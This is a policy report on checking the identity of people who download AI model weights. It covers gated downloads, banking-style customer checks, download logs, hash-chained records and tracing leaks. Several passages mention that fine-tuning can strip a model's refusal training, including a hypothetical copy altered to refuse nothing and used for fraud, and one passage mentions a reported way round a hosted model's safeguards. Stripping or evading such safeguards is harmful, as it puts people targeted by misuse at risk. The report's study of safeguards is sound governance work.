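# Identity Verification and Download Records for AI Model Weights

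## Model weights, gated downloads and what an identity check is meant to add

Identity verification for model weights is a proposed safeguard for AI models that people can download and run themselves. Before handing over the files, the developer or the website hosting them would check who is asking, then keep a record of who received what. Supporters want investigators to be able to trace a leak or harmful use back to a person. The identity check comes from banking. It would strengthen the gated download, which already exists and in its simplest form requires only an account, a form and a click.

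### Why nobody can take weights back

The weights of a trained AI model are numbers that software adjusts during training, over a vast number of examples, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define how a model behaves. They are stored in one or more files, and anyone who has those files can run the model on their own or rented machines without further help from the company that trained it.

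The holder can also change the model. A report on open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) lists several ways: fine-tuning (further training on new data), storing the weights at lower precision, removing some of them, and merging several models into one. These typically take far less money and skill than training a model from scratch. They let a hospital adapt a model to its own records, but they also let a criminal remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

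An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but this usually overstates their openness, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code needed to rebuild the model.

A company that keeps its model weights private can publish them later, but a company that has published them cannot make them private again, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Deleting the files from the site where the developer put them may still be worthwhile. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads can slow the spread. But people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on by other means. One such means is BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file to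 one another and no single party controls the distribution. The French company Mistral AI used it to release its own model Mixtral 8x7B.

The developer also cannot see what a downloaded model is asked, what it answers or how its holder changes it, because a model running on someone else's computer does not have to send any data back. Tse and colleagues conclude that the developer therefore cannot attribute a particular misuse to its source. An identity check at the point of download is an attempt to keep a little of the oversight that the developer loses by publishing the weights. The developer would know who first received a copy, but still not what happened to it afterwards.

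### Between hosting and free release

Developers have alternatives to publishing the weights to everyone. They can host the model, keeping the weights on servers they control while customers send requests through a website or an API (a connection through which one program calls another). They can give the weights to a few vetted researchers. They can also release the model in stages, as Z.AI, the Chinese developer that wrote the framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI, did with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Chosen security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access through an API, and finally it released the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a similar range of options and puts the critical boundary at the point where weights become public.

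A gated download sits close to that boundary, and which side it falls on depends on the gate. The weights leave the developer, but only for people who have an account and an approved request. Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the documentation of the best-known model hub (a platform that hosts weights for download), describes the usual arrangement. Users log in and agree to share their username and email address with the model's authors, who may ask for more information. The authors either admit everyone who fills in the form or review each request. They can block an account at any time, which prevents further downloads but doesn't affect files the user has already downloaded.

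*Apertus 1.5*, the 2026 report on the model of that name, describes a download gate that records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. The developers license the weights under Apache 2.0, which lets holders pass copies on, so a copy on another website would not in itself breach the licence. A developer who wants to trace leaks needs a stricter arrangement, beginning with terms that forbid redistribution, because a copy shared with permission is not a leak.

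In this report, a recipient is a person or organisation that obtained the weights directly from the developer or its authorised host. Someone who gets the file from a recipient, or from a stranger on a file-sharing network, is not a recipient, because they never went through the gated download and nobody checked their identity.

### Know your customer, in banking and in AI

Banks call their version of the check "know your customer", or KYC. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, summarise the American rules, which rest on the Bank Secrecy Act and on amendments in the USA PATRIOT Act. A bank must identify its customers, find out who really owns corporate customers, examine risky customers more closely, keep monitoring customers, and report suspicious activity to the government. Regulators did not enforce the reporting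 duties until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, promotes common standards across borders.

Checking a passport is only the first step in banking KYC. The bank also holds the money, sees each payment as it happens, can refuse the next one, and can compare what customers do with what they said they would do. Proposals to bring KYC into AI cover three different kinds of customer, which differ in how much the provider can see and stop after the identity check.

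Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to verify the identity of anyone who rents enough computing power to train a model at the frontier of capability. A cloud company bills for its chips by the hour, so it already knows roughly how much each customer uses, and it can cut a customer off at any stage. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud*. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud providers identify their foreign customers. AGORA, a catalogue of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed and not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. A newer rule uses export law. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule has required a licence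 since 19 November 2026 for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. An operator can hardly comply without finding out who owns its customers.

Other customers use a hosted model. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks some users for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* mentions a similar request for ID. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals who pass a check get models that block less of their work. In return, Anthropic usually retains data on their use to look for abuse, and it may narrow or withdraw their access.

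A company that hosts its own model can cut off every user's access to it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to make two of its models available to any foreign person. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide.

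Of the three groups, only recipients of weights can keep everything they came for while escaping the provider's oversight completely. Once the transfer finishes, the provider has no usage to meter and no server to switch off. It can close the recipient's account, but the recipient no longer needs one. The provider therefore gets only one chance to learn who a recipient is. Tse and colleagues note that the KYC measures in their earlier companion framework assume that the developer controls the interface between user and model, which it gives up by publishing the weights. They expect such checks to move to distribution platforms and the companies that run the models. An argument that KYC works for cloud customers or users of a hosted model needs further support before it applies to recipients of weights, because in both those settings the provider continues to monitor use.

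### Refusing, deterring and tracing

Once a developer has verified who an applicant is, it can use that knowledge to refuse them, for instance if they are on a sanctions list or cannot give a believable account of what they want the model for. The developer makes this decision before delivering the model, and needs some rule or judgement about who should not have it. After deciding, it has little further need of the applicant's documents.

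Deterrence applies to people who have been given access to the weights. A recipient who has shown a passport may be less willing to post the file on a public site, but only if they believe someone could trace the file to that passport. A developer might get some of this effect by bluffing, as shops do with dummy cameras, but the bluff stops working after the first leak that nobody traces.

Tracing, or attribution, means establishing which recipient a leaked file or a harmful use traces back to after something has gone wrong. Because this requires no judgement about who deserves access, even a gate that admits everyone can help an investigator, as long as the names are true and someone has kept them. Keeping them means storing identity data about mostly honest people, possibly for years.

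Accountability means deterring and tracing misuse, while refusing downloads is a form of access control. A person could support one without the other, for example by wanting records but doubting that developers can judge who should be refused. Heim and colleagues separate the two for cloud companies, where record keeping links customers to real people and allows attribution after an incident, while enforcement restricts what customers can get. The UK AI Security Institute's short entry on KYC for open-weight models groups selective access with gathering information on users to help monitor how they use a system. An identity check alone cannot provide that monitoring once the weights are downloaded.

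### One download from request to investigation

In a hypothetical case, a developer puts a capable model behind a gate on a model hub, with terms that forbid redistribution. Marta works for a small software company in Porto and wants the model for a translation product. She logs in and fills in a form with her name, email address, employer and purpose.

The developer may now accept the email address as it stands or ask for a passport and the company's registration number. If it accepts a false name here, every later step will rely on that name. The developer then approves the request, either automatically or after a person has read it. On Hugging Face, only Marta's account would get access, because the hub grants access to individual users, not organisations.

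Then the hub delivers the files and logs which account received which file, when, and from which network address. This log is the download record. It shows that Marta received a copy, but it can't identify a copy found elsewhere as hers, because her file is bit-for-bit identical to every other recipient's. To make her copy recognisable, the developer must build in a per-recipient mark, a hidden difference in the weights that is unique to her.

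Marta puts the model on a shared server for her colleagues, and a contractor takes a copy home. Some months later the file is on a file-sharing network and on a hub in another country. A copy hosted where the original gate does not apply is called a mirror. Somebody fine-tunes the model until it no longer refuses anything and posts that version as well. Thousands of people download one version or the other, and none of them appear in the developer's record. By then the fine-tuning may have damaged the mark, or somebody with another recipient's copy may have compared the two files and tried to hide the marks in both, which is called collusion.

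A fraud ring uses the altered version to write messages that trick pensioners out of their savings. The police have the messages and some bank accounts but, as is often the case with harmful uses, they do not have the model. Before anyone could look up a recipient in the download record, the police would have to show that a model wrote the messages, then which model it was, and then which copy. The developer has an easier time if it starts from the leak, because it can fetch the file from the network, search it for a mark and, if the mark has survived, find Marta's name.

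Meanwhile, the developer has been holding the passport details of Marta and every other recipient, nearly all of whom used the model only for their work. A student whose documents the system rejected never got the model. The identity check has these drawbacks even if nothing leaks.

Even if every link holds and the investigator reaches Marta, it is unclear what she should answer for. Tse and colleagues consider it an open question who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, proposes that each party should answer for the choices it controlled. By that standard, Marta answers for leaving the file on a server where a contractor could copy it, the contractor for taking it, and the fraud ring for the fraud, but of the three, the download record names only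 Marta.

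## How a recipient's identity is checked before a download

The download record in the example names Marta because she typed her own name. The check determines how easily she could have typed another. The usual checks, from weakest to strongest, are a form that applicants fill in themselves, a confirmed email address, an address or identifier that ties the applicant to a research institution, a government identity document matched to a live face, and an investigation of the applicant's organisation, including a search of sanctions lists. The gates on model weights described here rely on forms and email addresses, and sometimes a person reads the answers. The two strongest checks are used for hosted models, and developers would have to adapt them for weight downloads.

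### Forms and email addresses

Hugging Face approves requests for gated models automatically by default, so anyone with an account gets the files as soon as they agree to share their contact details. The developer can add questions with free text, tick boxes, dates or drop-down lists, including a list of countries. The hub's sample form has fields for the applicant's company, country and intended use, and a box the applicant ticks to promise non-commercial use.

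When approval is automatic, the access form establishes that somebody had an account and clicked a button. It takes the applicant a minute and costs the developer almost nothing, since the hub runs it. An applicant can get the files by lying, because nobody reads the answers before the download. Developers whose licence forbids distribution in the European Union can also choose to block users there. This check doesn't depend on the applicant's answers, because the hub works out each user's location from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Users can get round the block with a virtual private network, which relays their traffic through a computer somewhere else and costs a few euros a month.

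To confirm an email address, a website sends a message and waits for the applicant to click a link in it. This catches mistyped addresses and addresses that belong to other people. It also gives an investigator a working contact and an email company that may have more information about the account holder. It doesn't establish the applicant's name, since anyone can open several free mailboxes under invented names.

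Under manual approval, the developer sees lists of pending, accepted and rejected requests and decides each one on the hub's website or through an API. A rejected user cannot apply again unless the developer resets the request. Some developers use the API to move the check off the hub. When Meta first released Llama 2, it had applicants request access on its own website. A developer who does this can run a script that grants access on the hub to anyone who passed the outside check. A developer could therefore already add a passport check to an ordinary gated repository without the hub having to build one.

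The person reading the form still has only what the applicant wrote, and a liar can write a believable sentence about research as easily as a student can. Honest applicants may not learn why a developer refused them. After Meta rejected their request for access to its image model SAM 3, the user hallowheart, who gave their affiliation as Harbin Institute of Technology, asked publicly on the model's page whether Meta needed more information (*Request for reconsideration of gated model access*).

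### Institutional addresses

Several medical models require an email address from a university, hospital or similar institution. One is UNI, which analyses microscope images of tissue and comes from MahmoodLab, a laboratory at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital. The *Model Card for UNI* requires applicants to add an institutional address to their Hugging Face account, confirm it and make it their primary address. The lab denies requests from Gmail, Hotmail or QQ addresses. It may also refuse applicants who abbreviate their name, don't spell out their affiliation, give too little detail about their research or use an email domain it doesn't recognise. Recipients may not share the file, even with colleagues, who must register separately.

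The company Bioptimus has a similar rule for academic users of its pathology model H-Optimus-1. The developers of MUSK, another pathology model, do too, and explained the rule to a master's student in a discussion on the model's page (CarlosYang18's *Request for MUSK Weights for my master's thesis project*). Applicants who had used personal addresses had to correct them and apply again.

An institutional email address shows that a university or hospital gave the recipient a mailbox. The institution presumably checked who they were when it hired or enrolled them, so the developer benefits from that check without having to repeat it. After a leak, the developer can also ask the institution's IT department whose address it was, whereas with a free mailbox there may be nobody to ask.

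The developer still spends time on the requests, and a small lab may not have much time. In *How to get approval?*, another discussion on Hugging Face, an applicant asked a Harvard pathology lab why it had refused them. The lab replied that the applicant had used a private email address, and that it had hundreds of requests and could not deal with access problems. The applicant had an institutional address on the account but had not set it as the primary one.

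Dishonest applicants can take advantage of how freely institutions give email addresses to students, visitors and contractors. Some people keep their addresses after leaving, and anyone who steals a password can use the address that goes with it. Honest people without an institution cannot pass the check. Marta would fail UNI's standard check because she works for a company, and the lab asks companies to write to the corresponding author instead.

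The best-known model with this kind of gate is probably AlphaFold 3, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other biological molecules. The code is public, but researchers must request the weights from Google DeepMind. On the request form, applicants enter their name, country, organisation and the organisation's country, and link to a web page confirming that the organisation exists, which can be a LinkedIn page. They also give two email addresses, one from their organisation and one for a Google account. Google grants access at its sole discretion and aims to answer within two or three business days.

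In its published instructions for researchers, Boston University explains that the download link is sent to the applicant's organisational email address. The applicant then uses the Google account to log in and download the weights. Someone who applies with a professor's name and address can't get the link without access to the professor's email, so Google doesn't need a separate confirmation step.

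The same instructions show how easily a genuine researcher can be rejected. Staff whose university mail runs on Outlook must enter a Gmail address in the Google field, because Google will reject the request if they enter their university address there. The university's computing staff cannot intervene. Google's terms allow some sharing within an organisation, and the form includes a question about whether the applicant intends to give colleagues access, for instance on a shared computing cluster. Boston University tells its researchers to answer no and to request their own copies. Google therefore knows the individual users there, whereas a shared copy would have given it only one name for the whole cluster.

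Most of the conditions on the form concern commercial use and competition. Recipients must belong to non-commercial organisations, and they may not use the model's output to train similar structure-prediction models. Google keeps the request and puts an identifier in each file, so the form is a working example of identifying recipients of weights. It is weaker evidence about screening for danger, because it mainly serves to separate universities from companies.

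### Someone to vouch for the applicant

PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data, goes further by asking a second person about the applicant. It has more than 250,000 registered users in over 180 countries. Most of its material is open to anyone, but some collections, such as the MIMIC hospital records, require "credentialed access."

PhysioNet applies the same procedure to some model weights, including the medical language models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters that Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Me-LLaMA*. They trained the models partly on MIMIC patient notes, and they warn that language models can leak sensitive information. The procedure therefore protects the patients whose records were used in training, and does not imply that the models are dangerous in other ways.

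PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* explains that applicants describe themselves and their research, and a staff member decides whether they have a legitimate interest in the material. Staff may email a reference, and the application can stay pending until the reference answers. Students and postdocs give their supervisor as the reference, according to Georgia Tech's guide for participants in an event using PhysioNet data, *April 16, 2026 BME-Sponsored Biomedical STAR-AI Hackathon*. Some datasets also require a free course on research with human data, and applicants sign a data use agreement before downloading. Each user needs individual access, so a professor cannot share the files with a class.

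PhysioNet recommends that applicants add an institutional email address or link an ORCID profile. ORCID is a free service that gives each researcher a permanent number and a page listing their positions and publications. Anyone can open a profile, so having one is weak evidence of who someone is. But universities can add employment or education records to a profile and publishers can add articles, and Lyrasis, a library non-profit, reports that these entries make PhysioNet's reviews quicker and more reliable. A reviewer has more reason to trust a position recorded by a university than one entered by the applicant.

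This procedure establishes more than an email address can, because the applicant has a plausible reason for wanting the files and someone with a reputation of their own has vouched for them. An impostor would have to deceive or recruit that person. The procedure also takes much longer. PhysioNet usually needs one or two weeks and offers no expedited review, and in April 2022 it warned that a backlog of applications could cause delays of up to 45 days (PhysioNet, 2022). A researcher studying archived hospital records can perhaps wait that long, but a developer releasing a popular general-purpose model would face far more applicants, many with no supervisor to name.

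### Identity documents and live faces

Anthropic and OpenAI require some users of their hosted models to verify their identity with an identity document, such as a passport. Applicants don't need to belong to an organization to pass this kind of check. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona Identities, to run its checks. The user holds a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card in front of a phone camera. Anthropic does not accept scans, screenshots or digital identity cards. It sometimes also asks for a selfie, which helps to show that the applicant is the person on the document. When the checks began, TechRadar reported that Anthropic had told users the process typically takes under five minutes.

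If it works, the identity check ties an account to a legal name and a face. It can also limit how many accounts one person opens. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* allows an individual to verify only one account or organisation, whereas a check on free email addresses sets no such limit. The identity check doesn't establish where the person works or what they want the model for.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, puts the one-time fee for standard identity verification services, such as Stripe Identity or ORCID, at under $2 per user. The figure does not come from a trial, and it covers only the providers' services. It excludes the cost of the developer's staff, who have to handle appeals and people whose documents don't scan.

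Wybitul's proposal applies to hosted models, and much of its appeal depends on that. Experts would sort a model's possible answers into categories by risk. In biology, for example, basic knowledge would stay open to everyone, laboratory protocols for CRISPR gene editing would require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. Software would classify each answer as the model produced it, and if the user lacked the credential for that category, the system could refuse to answer or log the exchange more closely. Most people would never face a check. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

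A download can't work that way, because the recipient gets every category of answer at once. The developer must either ask everyone for the credential that the most dangerous category requires or accept that some recipients will have that material without it. Under the first option, someone who wants help with a cover letter faces the same check as a virologist. Wybitul considers one arrangement that would also work for weights, in which the developer trains separate models with different knowledge and gives each user the one they qualify for. A model trained without the dangerous knowledge needs less protection. But Wybitul considers it impractical for a company to train and maintain what could be dozens of versions.

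Honest people fail document checks for reasons such as a blurred photo or an expired card. Anthropic allows several attempts and has a form for those who still can't pass. OpenAI says nobody can manually override a result, and it doesn't give further details of a decision. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an independent developer reported completing every step and then finding the status "Identity rejected" with no way to retry. This is one person's account, and the reason is unknown. OpenAI lets unverified customers keep the access they already have, but an applicant for weights who fails would have no existing copy to use.

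Better cameras and software make it harder for an impostor to use a forged document, but they don't help against an accomplice. If someone pays a friend with a genuine passport to request the weights, the friend will pass the document and face checks, and the download record will show the friend's name.

### Organisations and sanctions lists

When the applicant is a company, the developer can check both the company and the person filling in the form. OpenAI's business check may require the organisation's legal name, address, tax or registration number, intended use of the service, and proof that the person is authorised to act for it. Reviewers may compare these details with official registers and carry out what OpenAI calls compliance or risk screening. Anthropic collects the company's registration details and the representative's photo ID.

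Business verification can show that a company exists and that the applicant represents it. Sanctions screening then compares names with government lists of people and organisations that others are barred from dealing with. Governments write the lists and keep the company registers, while the developer or a contractor does the searching. The work takes longer than a passport scan, especially if ownership runs through several countries, and has to be repeated when the lists change. A new company whose name isn't on a list will pass, and so will a respectable one with a dishonest employee. An honest person may be stopped because they share a name with someone on a list.

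PhysioNet's *2025 News* (2025) describes a US Justice Department rule that restricts the transfer of bulk sensitive personal data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and to "covered persons", meaning people or organisations connected with those countries. In July 2025, PhysioNet began blocking certain datasets for users with IP addresses or affiliations in those countries and for covered persons elsewhere, regardless of their references. It told users that the block was a legal obligation and not a judgement on their work.

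### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic shut down two models in June 2026 after the Commerce Department ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them. The order gave the company no time to sort its customers by nationality. Anthropic had released both models on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The order came on 12 June, after the government learned of a way to get round some of Fable 5's safeguards.

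The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. It covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

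Anthropic was already checking some users' identity documents by then, but these were not enough to sort its customers by nationality. It had asked for documents only in a few situations, so it had none for most customers. Even the documents it did see might not have established nationality, since many countries issue driving licences to foreign residents. Greenberg Traurig also points out that many people use a model through their employer's software, or through another company's product connected by API. Anthropic could know which business was paying without knowing which of its staff was using the model.

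The government eased the order in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic meanwhile trained new software to block the reported method. On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, and access returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure the model was aligned with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

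For Mythos 5, the government approved whole organisations, including their foreign staff, and for Fable 5 it dropped the restriction, so neither step required Anthropic to check anyone's nationality. Checking a list of organisations is far easier than checking every user, which may be why trusted partners regained access first.

The episode shows that an identity check helps only with the attributes it was designed to collect. A developer that has recorded only names and institutional addresses for 50,000 recipients couldn't tell a government how many of them are foreign nationals. The episode doesn't prove that a company can't check nationality at scale. Anthropic had no notice, and Reddie remarks that shutting the models down may also have served a political purpose. With several months to prepare, the company could have asked customers for passports and admitted those who passed.

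Weights are easier to gate in one respect, because the developer checks each recipient only once and doesn't have to answer right away. Google, for example, takes a few days to answer requests for the AlphaFold 3 weights. But if the weights of Fable 5 had been available for download since 9 June, an order on 12 June would have stopped only new downloads.

### Fifty thousand applicants

Suppose a developer requires a passport and a live selfie from everyone who wants to download a new model. Of 50,000 applicants, 10 intend serious harm. After retries and appeals, the check wrongly refuses 1% of people with genuine documents. The 1% is assumed for easy arithmetic, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

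The developer turns away 1% of the 49,990 honest applicants, or about 500 people. At $2 each, the checks cost $100,000, which is small compared with the cost of training a large model. Having staff also spend five minutes reading each application would take over 4,000 hours, or more than two years of one person's work.

If the 10 harmful applicants use their own passports, the check refuses each with a probability of 1%, the same as for any other applicant. On average, it stops 0.1 of them and admits 9.9. About 49,500 people pass in total, and one in 5,000 of them intends harm, the same proportion as before the check. The proportion doesn't change because the check refuses people for blurred photographs and expired cards, which are unrelated to their plans.

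A developer can use a recipient's name to find other information that bears on intent. If 2 of the 10 are on a sanctions list and gave their real names, a search will find them. The other 8 have nothing on record against them yet. They may be students or employees with ordinary careers, and some may not form the plan until long after the download.

The developer could add a reviewer who judges each applicant's stated purpose. Suppose the reviewer catches 5 of the 10 harmful applicants, which seems generous given that applicants write their own descriptions, and the combined process still refuses 1% of honest people. The developer then refuses about 100 honest applicants for every harmful one, and 5 harmful applicants still get the model. Even if the reviewer caught 9, the tenth could give the others a complete copy. If the reviewer caught all 10, the process could refuse at most about 0.02%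 of honest applicants, or one in 5,000, without refusing more honest people than harmful ones.

These figures suggest that passport checks are a poor way to choose recipients, though the figures exclude anyone who decides not to apply after seeing the request for a passport. Wybitul expects identity checks to serve mainly as a deterrent and a source of records for investigations after an incident, and relies on professional certificates for the more dangerous material. By that standard, the check succeeds if it records the real names of the 9.9 harmful applicants it admits.

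## What a download record holds and what it can show about a leak

A real name helps an investigator only if the developer can connect it to a particular download of a particular file, and a list of approved applicants isn't enough to do that. A useful record has seven fields, and Hugging Face's gate provides only some of them.

| Field | Use after a leak | What Hugging Face gives the developer |
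|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Connects the account to a person | The name and email address on the account, unverified |
| Account | Groups everything one user requested | Username and status of the request |
| Access token | Tells a user's scripts and machines apart | Nothing |
| Time of download | Rules out people who got the file after the leak | Time of the access request; download times only in a paid log without names |
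| Network address | May match the address that first shared the leaked file | Country and region or city, in the same paid log |
| File version and hash | Ties the leaked file to one release | Name of the repository only |
| Licence accepted | Establishes what the recipient promised | Answers to the form, such as a ticked box |

An access token is a string of characters that a script sends to the hub instead of a password. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing one number in a file produces a completely different hash, so an investigator can compare two very large files by comparing their hashes.

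### What the hub hands over

The main source of names is a report of access requests, which the owner of a gated model on Hugging Face can download. It lists each user's ID, name, email address, request status and the time they first made the request. It doesn't cover downloads, so an approved user who never downloaded the file looks the same in the report as one who downloaded it onto five machines.

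Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a spreadsheet, available to organisations on a paid plan, with the number of downloads per repository per day. These figures include repeat downloads by the same user. Hugging Face also sells a log with one line per request as an add-on to its Enterprise Plus plan. Each line includes the time, the repository, the user's country and region or city, and the software that made the request. The log replaces the username with a hash that the developer cannot turn back into an account, and it has no column for the file or its version.

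The developer therefore has names in one list and downloads in another, but it might be able to match some of them by timing. If a user in Portugal gets automatic approval at 14:02, and a new hashed user in Porto starts downloading at 14:03, they are probably the same person. This could work for an obscure model with three requests a day, but it would soon fail for a popular one.

Two other Hugging Face logs are of limited use for tracing a leak. *Audit Logs* covers actions by members of the developer's own organisation, with the person, time, location and an anonymised network address, but its listed events do not include downloads. It could still help after a leak, because it includes changes to a repository's visibility and gating, and might show that an employee had briefly turned gating off. *Download Analytics* gives the total data each member of an organisation has downloaded and the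 date of their latest download, but not which files. A company that suspected one of its own staff could at least see who had downloaded several hundred gigabytes.

The hub presumably records more than it gives developers, since it has to check a user's login or token before sending a gated file. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Privacy Policy*, a third-party summary, the hub automatically collects IP addresses, locations, device details and login activity. An investigator with a court order might obtain these, if the hub still has them. Hugging Face keeps the usage data behind its bandwidth figures for 90 days, but a leak can surface much later.

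Developers who want all seven fields in one place can deliver the files themselves or run their own approval system alongside the hub. They should also save the licence wording that each user accepted, because a ticked box is poor evidence of agreement if nobody can find the text it referred to.

### Making changes to the log visible

If a developer accuses a recipient of leaking a model, the recipient may reasonably ask whether anyone has edited the log. The developer has an interest in the answer, particularly if the leaker might be one of its own employees. It can make the log tamper-evident, so that later changes are detectable, by using each entry's hash to compute the next entry's hash.

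The example log below has three entries. Its codes are invented and have four characters, whereas a common type of real hash has 64.

| Entry | Code of previous entry | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marta, version 1.0, 3 March, 10:14 | none | a41f |
| 2. Jonas, version 1.0, 3 March, 11:02 | a41f | 09be |
| 3. Aisha, version 1.1, 4 March, 08:30 | 09be | e7d3 |

If H stands for the hash calculation, the codes are:

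h₁ = H(entry 1)
h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)
h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

Suppose an employee replaces Marta's name with Pavel's in the first entry. Anyone who recalculates that entry's code now gets, say, 5c20, which doesn't match the stored a41f. The employee can overwrite a41f with 5c20, but that changes the input to the second calculation, so 09be no longer matches either. To hide the change, the employee has to recalculate every code to the end of the log.

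A computer can do that for thousands of entries in a moment, so the chain alone gives little protection against an insider. The developer also has to keep the latest code where the insider can't change it, for example by sending it to an outside auditor every evening. If the auditor holds e7d3 and the log now ends in a different code, somebody has changed at least one of the three entries. The auditor doesn't need to see any names, because the code doesn't reveal the entries.

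The comparison doesn't identify who made the change, and the developer needs a backup to recover the original entry. It also doesn't protect entries added since the last code went to the auditor. Hugging Face's description of its audit logs doesn't mention such a chain.

Deleting an entry also breaks the chain, which is a problem if data-protection law requires the developer to erase someone's details. The usual solution is to store each entry separately and chain only a hash of the entry combined with a random number. The developer can then delete the name and the random number without breaking the chain.

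### From a leaked file to 300 names

Suppose 4,000 recipients downloaded a model before it appeared on a file-sharing network, and the leaked file's hash matches that of the official release. All 4,000 recipients had the same file, so the match confirms that the leak is genuine but doesn't identify its source. If the file came from a recipient, and there is not yet any reason to suspect one more than another, each has a 1 in 4,000 (0.025%) chance of being the source.

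The developer has to count people. The hub's download total alone isn't enough, because 4,000 downloads might come from 2,500 people, some of whom downloaded the file twice.

Version and timing can shorten the list of possible leakers. Suppose the developer replaced the files with a corrected version on 1 March, and a leaked copy of that version appeared on 5 March. If 300 recipients downloaded the new version in those four days, the other 3,700 are ruled out, and the probability for each remaining person rises to 1 in 300, or about 0.33%. Without the update, timing would have ruled out only people who downloaded after the leak, because a leaker may keep a file for months before posting it. If the leaker converts the weights to another format, the hash also changes, and the developer would have to convert each of its own versions in the same way and compare the results.

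A leak may also come from an employee who copied the file or from someone who broke into the developer's servers. If the developer puts the chance of either at 20%, the 300 recipients share the remaining 80%, and each one's probability of being the source falls to about 0.27%.

Accusing one of the 300 recipients requires evidence that fits that person far better than the others. Suppose the leaker's forum posts contain an unusual spelling mistake, and the developer finds the same mistake in one recipient's emails. If one innocent person in 100 makes it, about three innocent recipients do. Even if the leaker certainly makes it too, the recipient whose emails the developer read has only about a one in four chance of being the leaker. A developer who hasn't read the other recipients' emails won't see the other matches and may overestimate the evidence.

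To be 95% sure that one recipient leaked the file, the odds must rise from 299 to 1 against to 19 to 1 in favour. That takes evidence about 5,700 times more likely if that person leaked the file than if somebody else did, or about 76,000 times if the starting point is all 4,000 recipients. A shared home city is far too weak. Stronger evidence that might be enough includes the original upload on the recipient's computer, a message boasting about it, or a network address that belongs to the recipient's home and was the first to share the file. A per-recipient mark in the weights could also be enough, without a search of anybody's computer.

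A list of 300 names still has some uses. The developer can write to all 300 and ask whether anyone has noticed a break-in. It can give the list to the police, who can compare it with names from other sources. It could also close all 300 accounts, but if one recipient was responsible, this would punish 299 innocent people.

### Stolen tokens and hacked recipients

Even a record that leads to one name may lead to the wrong person. The hub checks that a script has a valid token, but it can't tell whether the token's owner is the one running the script. If someone copies Marta's token from a file she left online, they can download every gated model she has access to, and the log will list each download under her name.

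Thieves can also take tokens from the hub. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* describes an earlier incident in which Hugging Face suspected that intruders had accessed some of the secrets stored in Spaces, its service for running AI applications. Those secrets included Hugging Face tokens, and the company revoked a number of them. The report doesn't mention anyone using the tokens to download gated models, but someone else may have had an innocent user's token for a while.

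A complete record can help a user whose credentials were stolen. If Marta always downloads from Porto and one request came from another continent with unfamiliar software, she can argue that someone else made it. Her argument is much weaker if the developer kept only her name and the date, so recording the token and network address can protect users as well as help catch leakers.

The other possibility is that Marta downloaded the file herself and somebody stole it from her. Every field in the record is then correct, including the address and the time, and a mark in the leaked copy would also lead to her. An investigator has to look at her server to find out whether she posted the file, let a contractor take it, or lost it to a remote hacker.

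Recipients don't always keep the file on their own machines. The cloud company Exoscale, for example, lets customers run gated models on its hardware. A customer supplies a Hugging Face token when importing a model, and Exoscale stores a copy that the service uses from then on. The hub records a download under the customer's token, but the file is in a data centre whose staff never went through the model's access process.

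### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. *Runaway LLaMA* describes access as open to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who requested it and agreed to a non-commercial licence. Meta considered requests case by case and gave approved applicants a download link.

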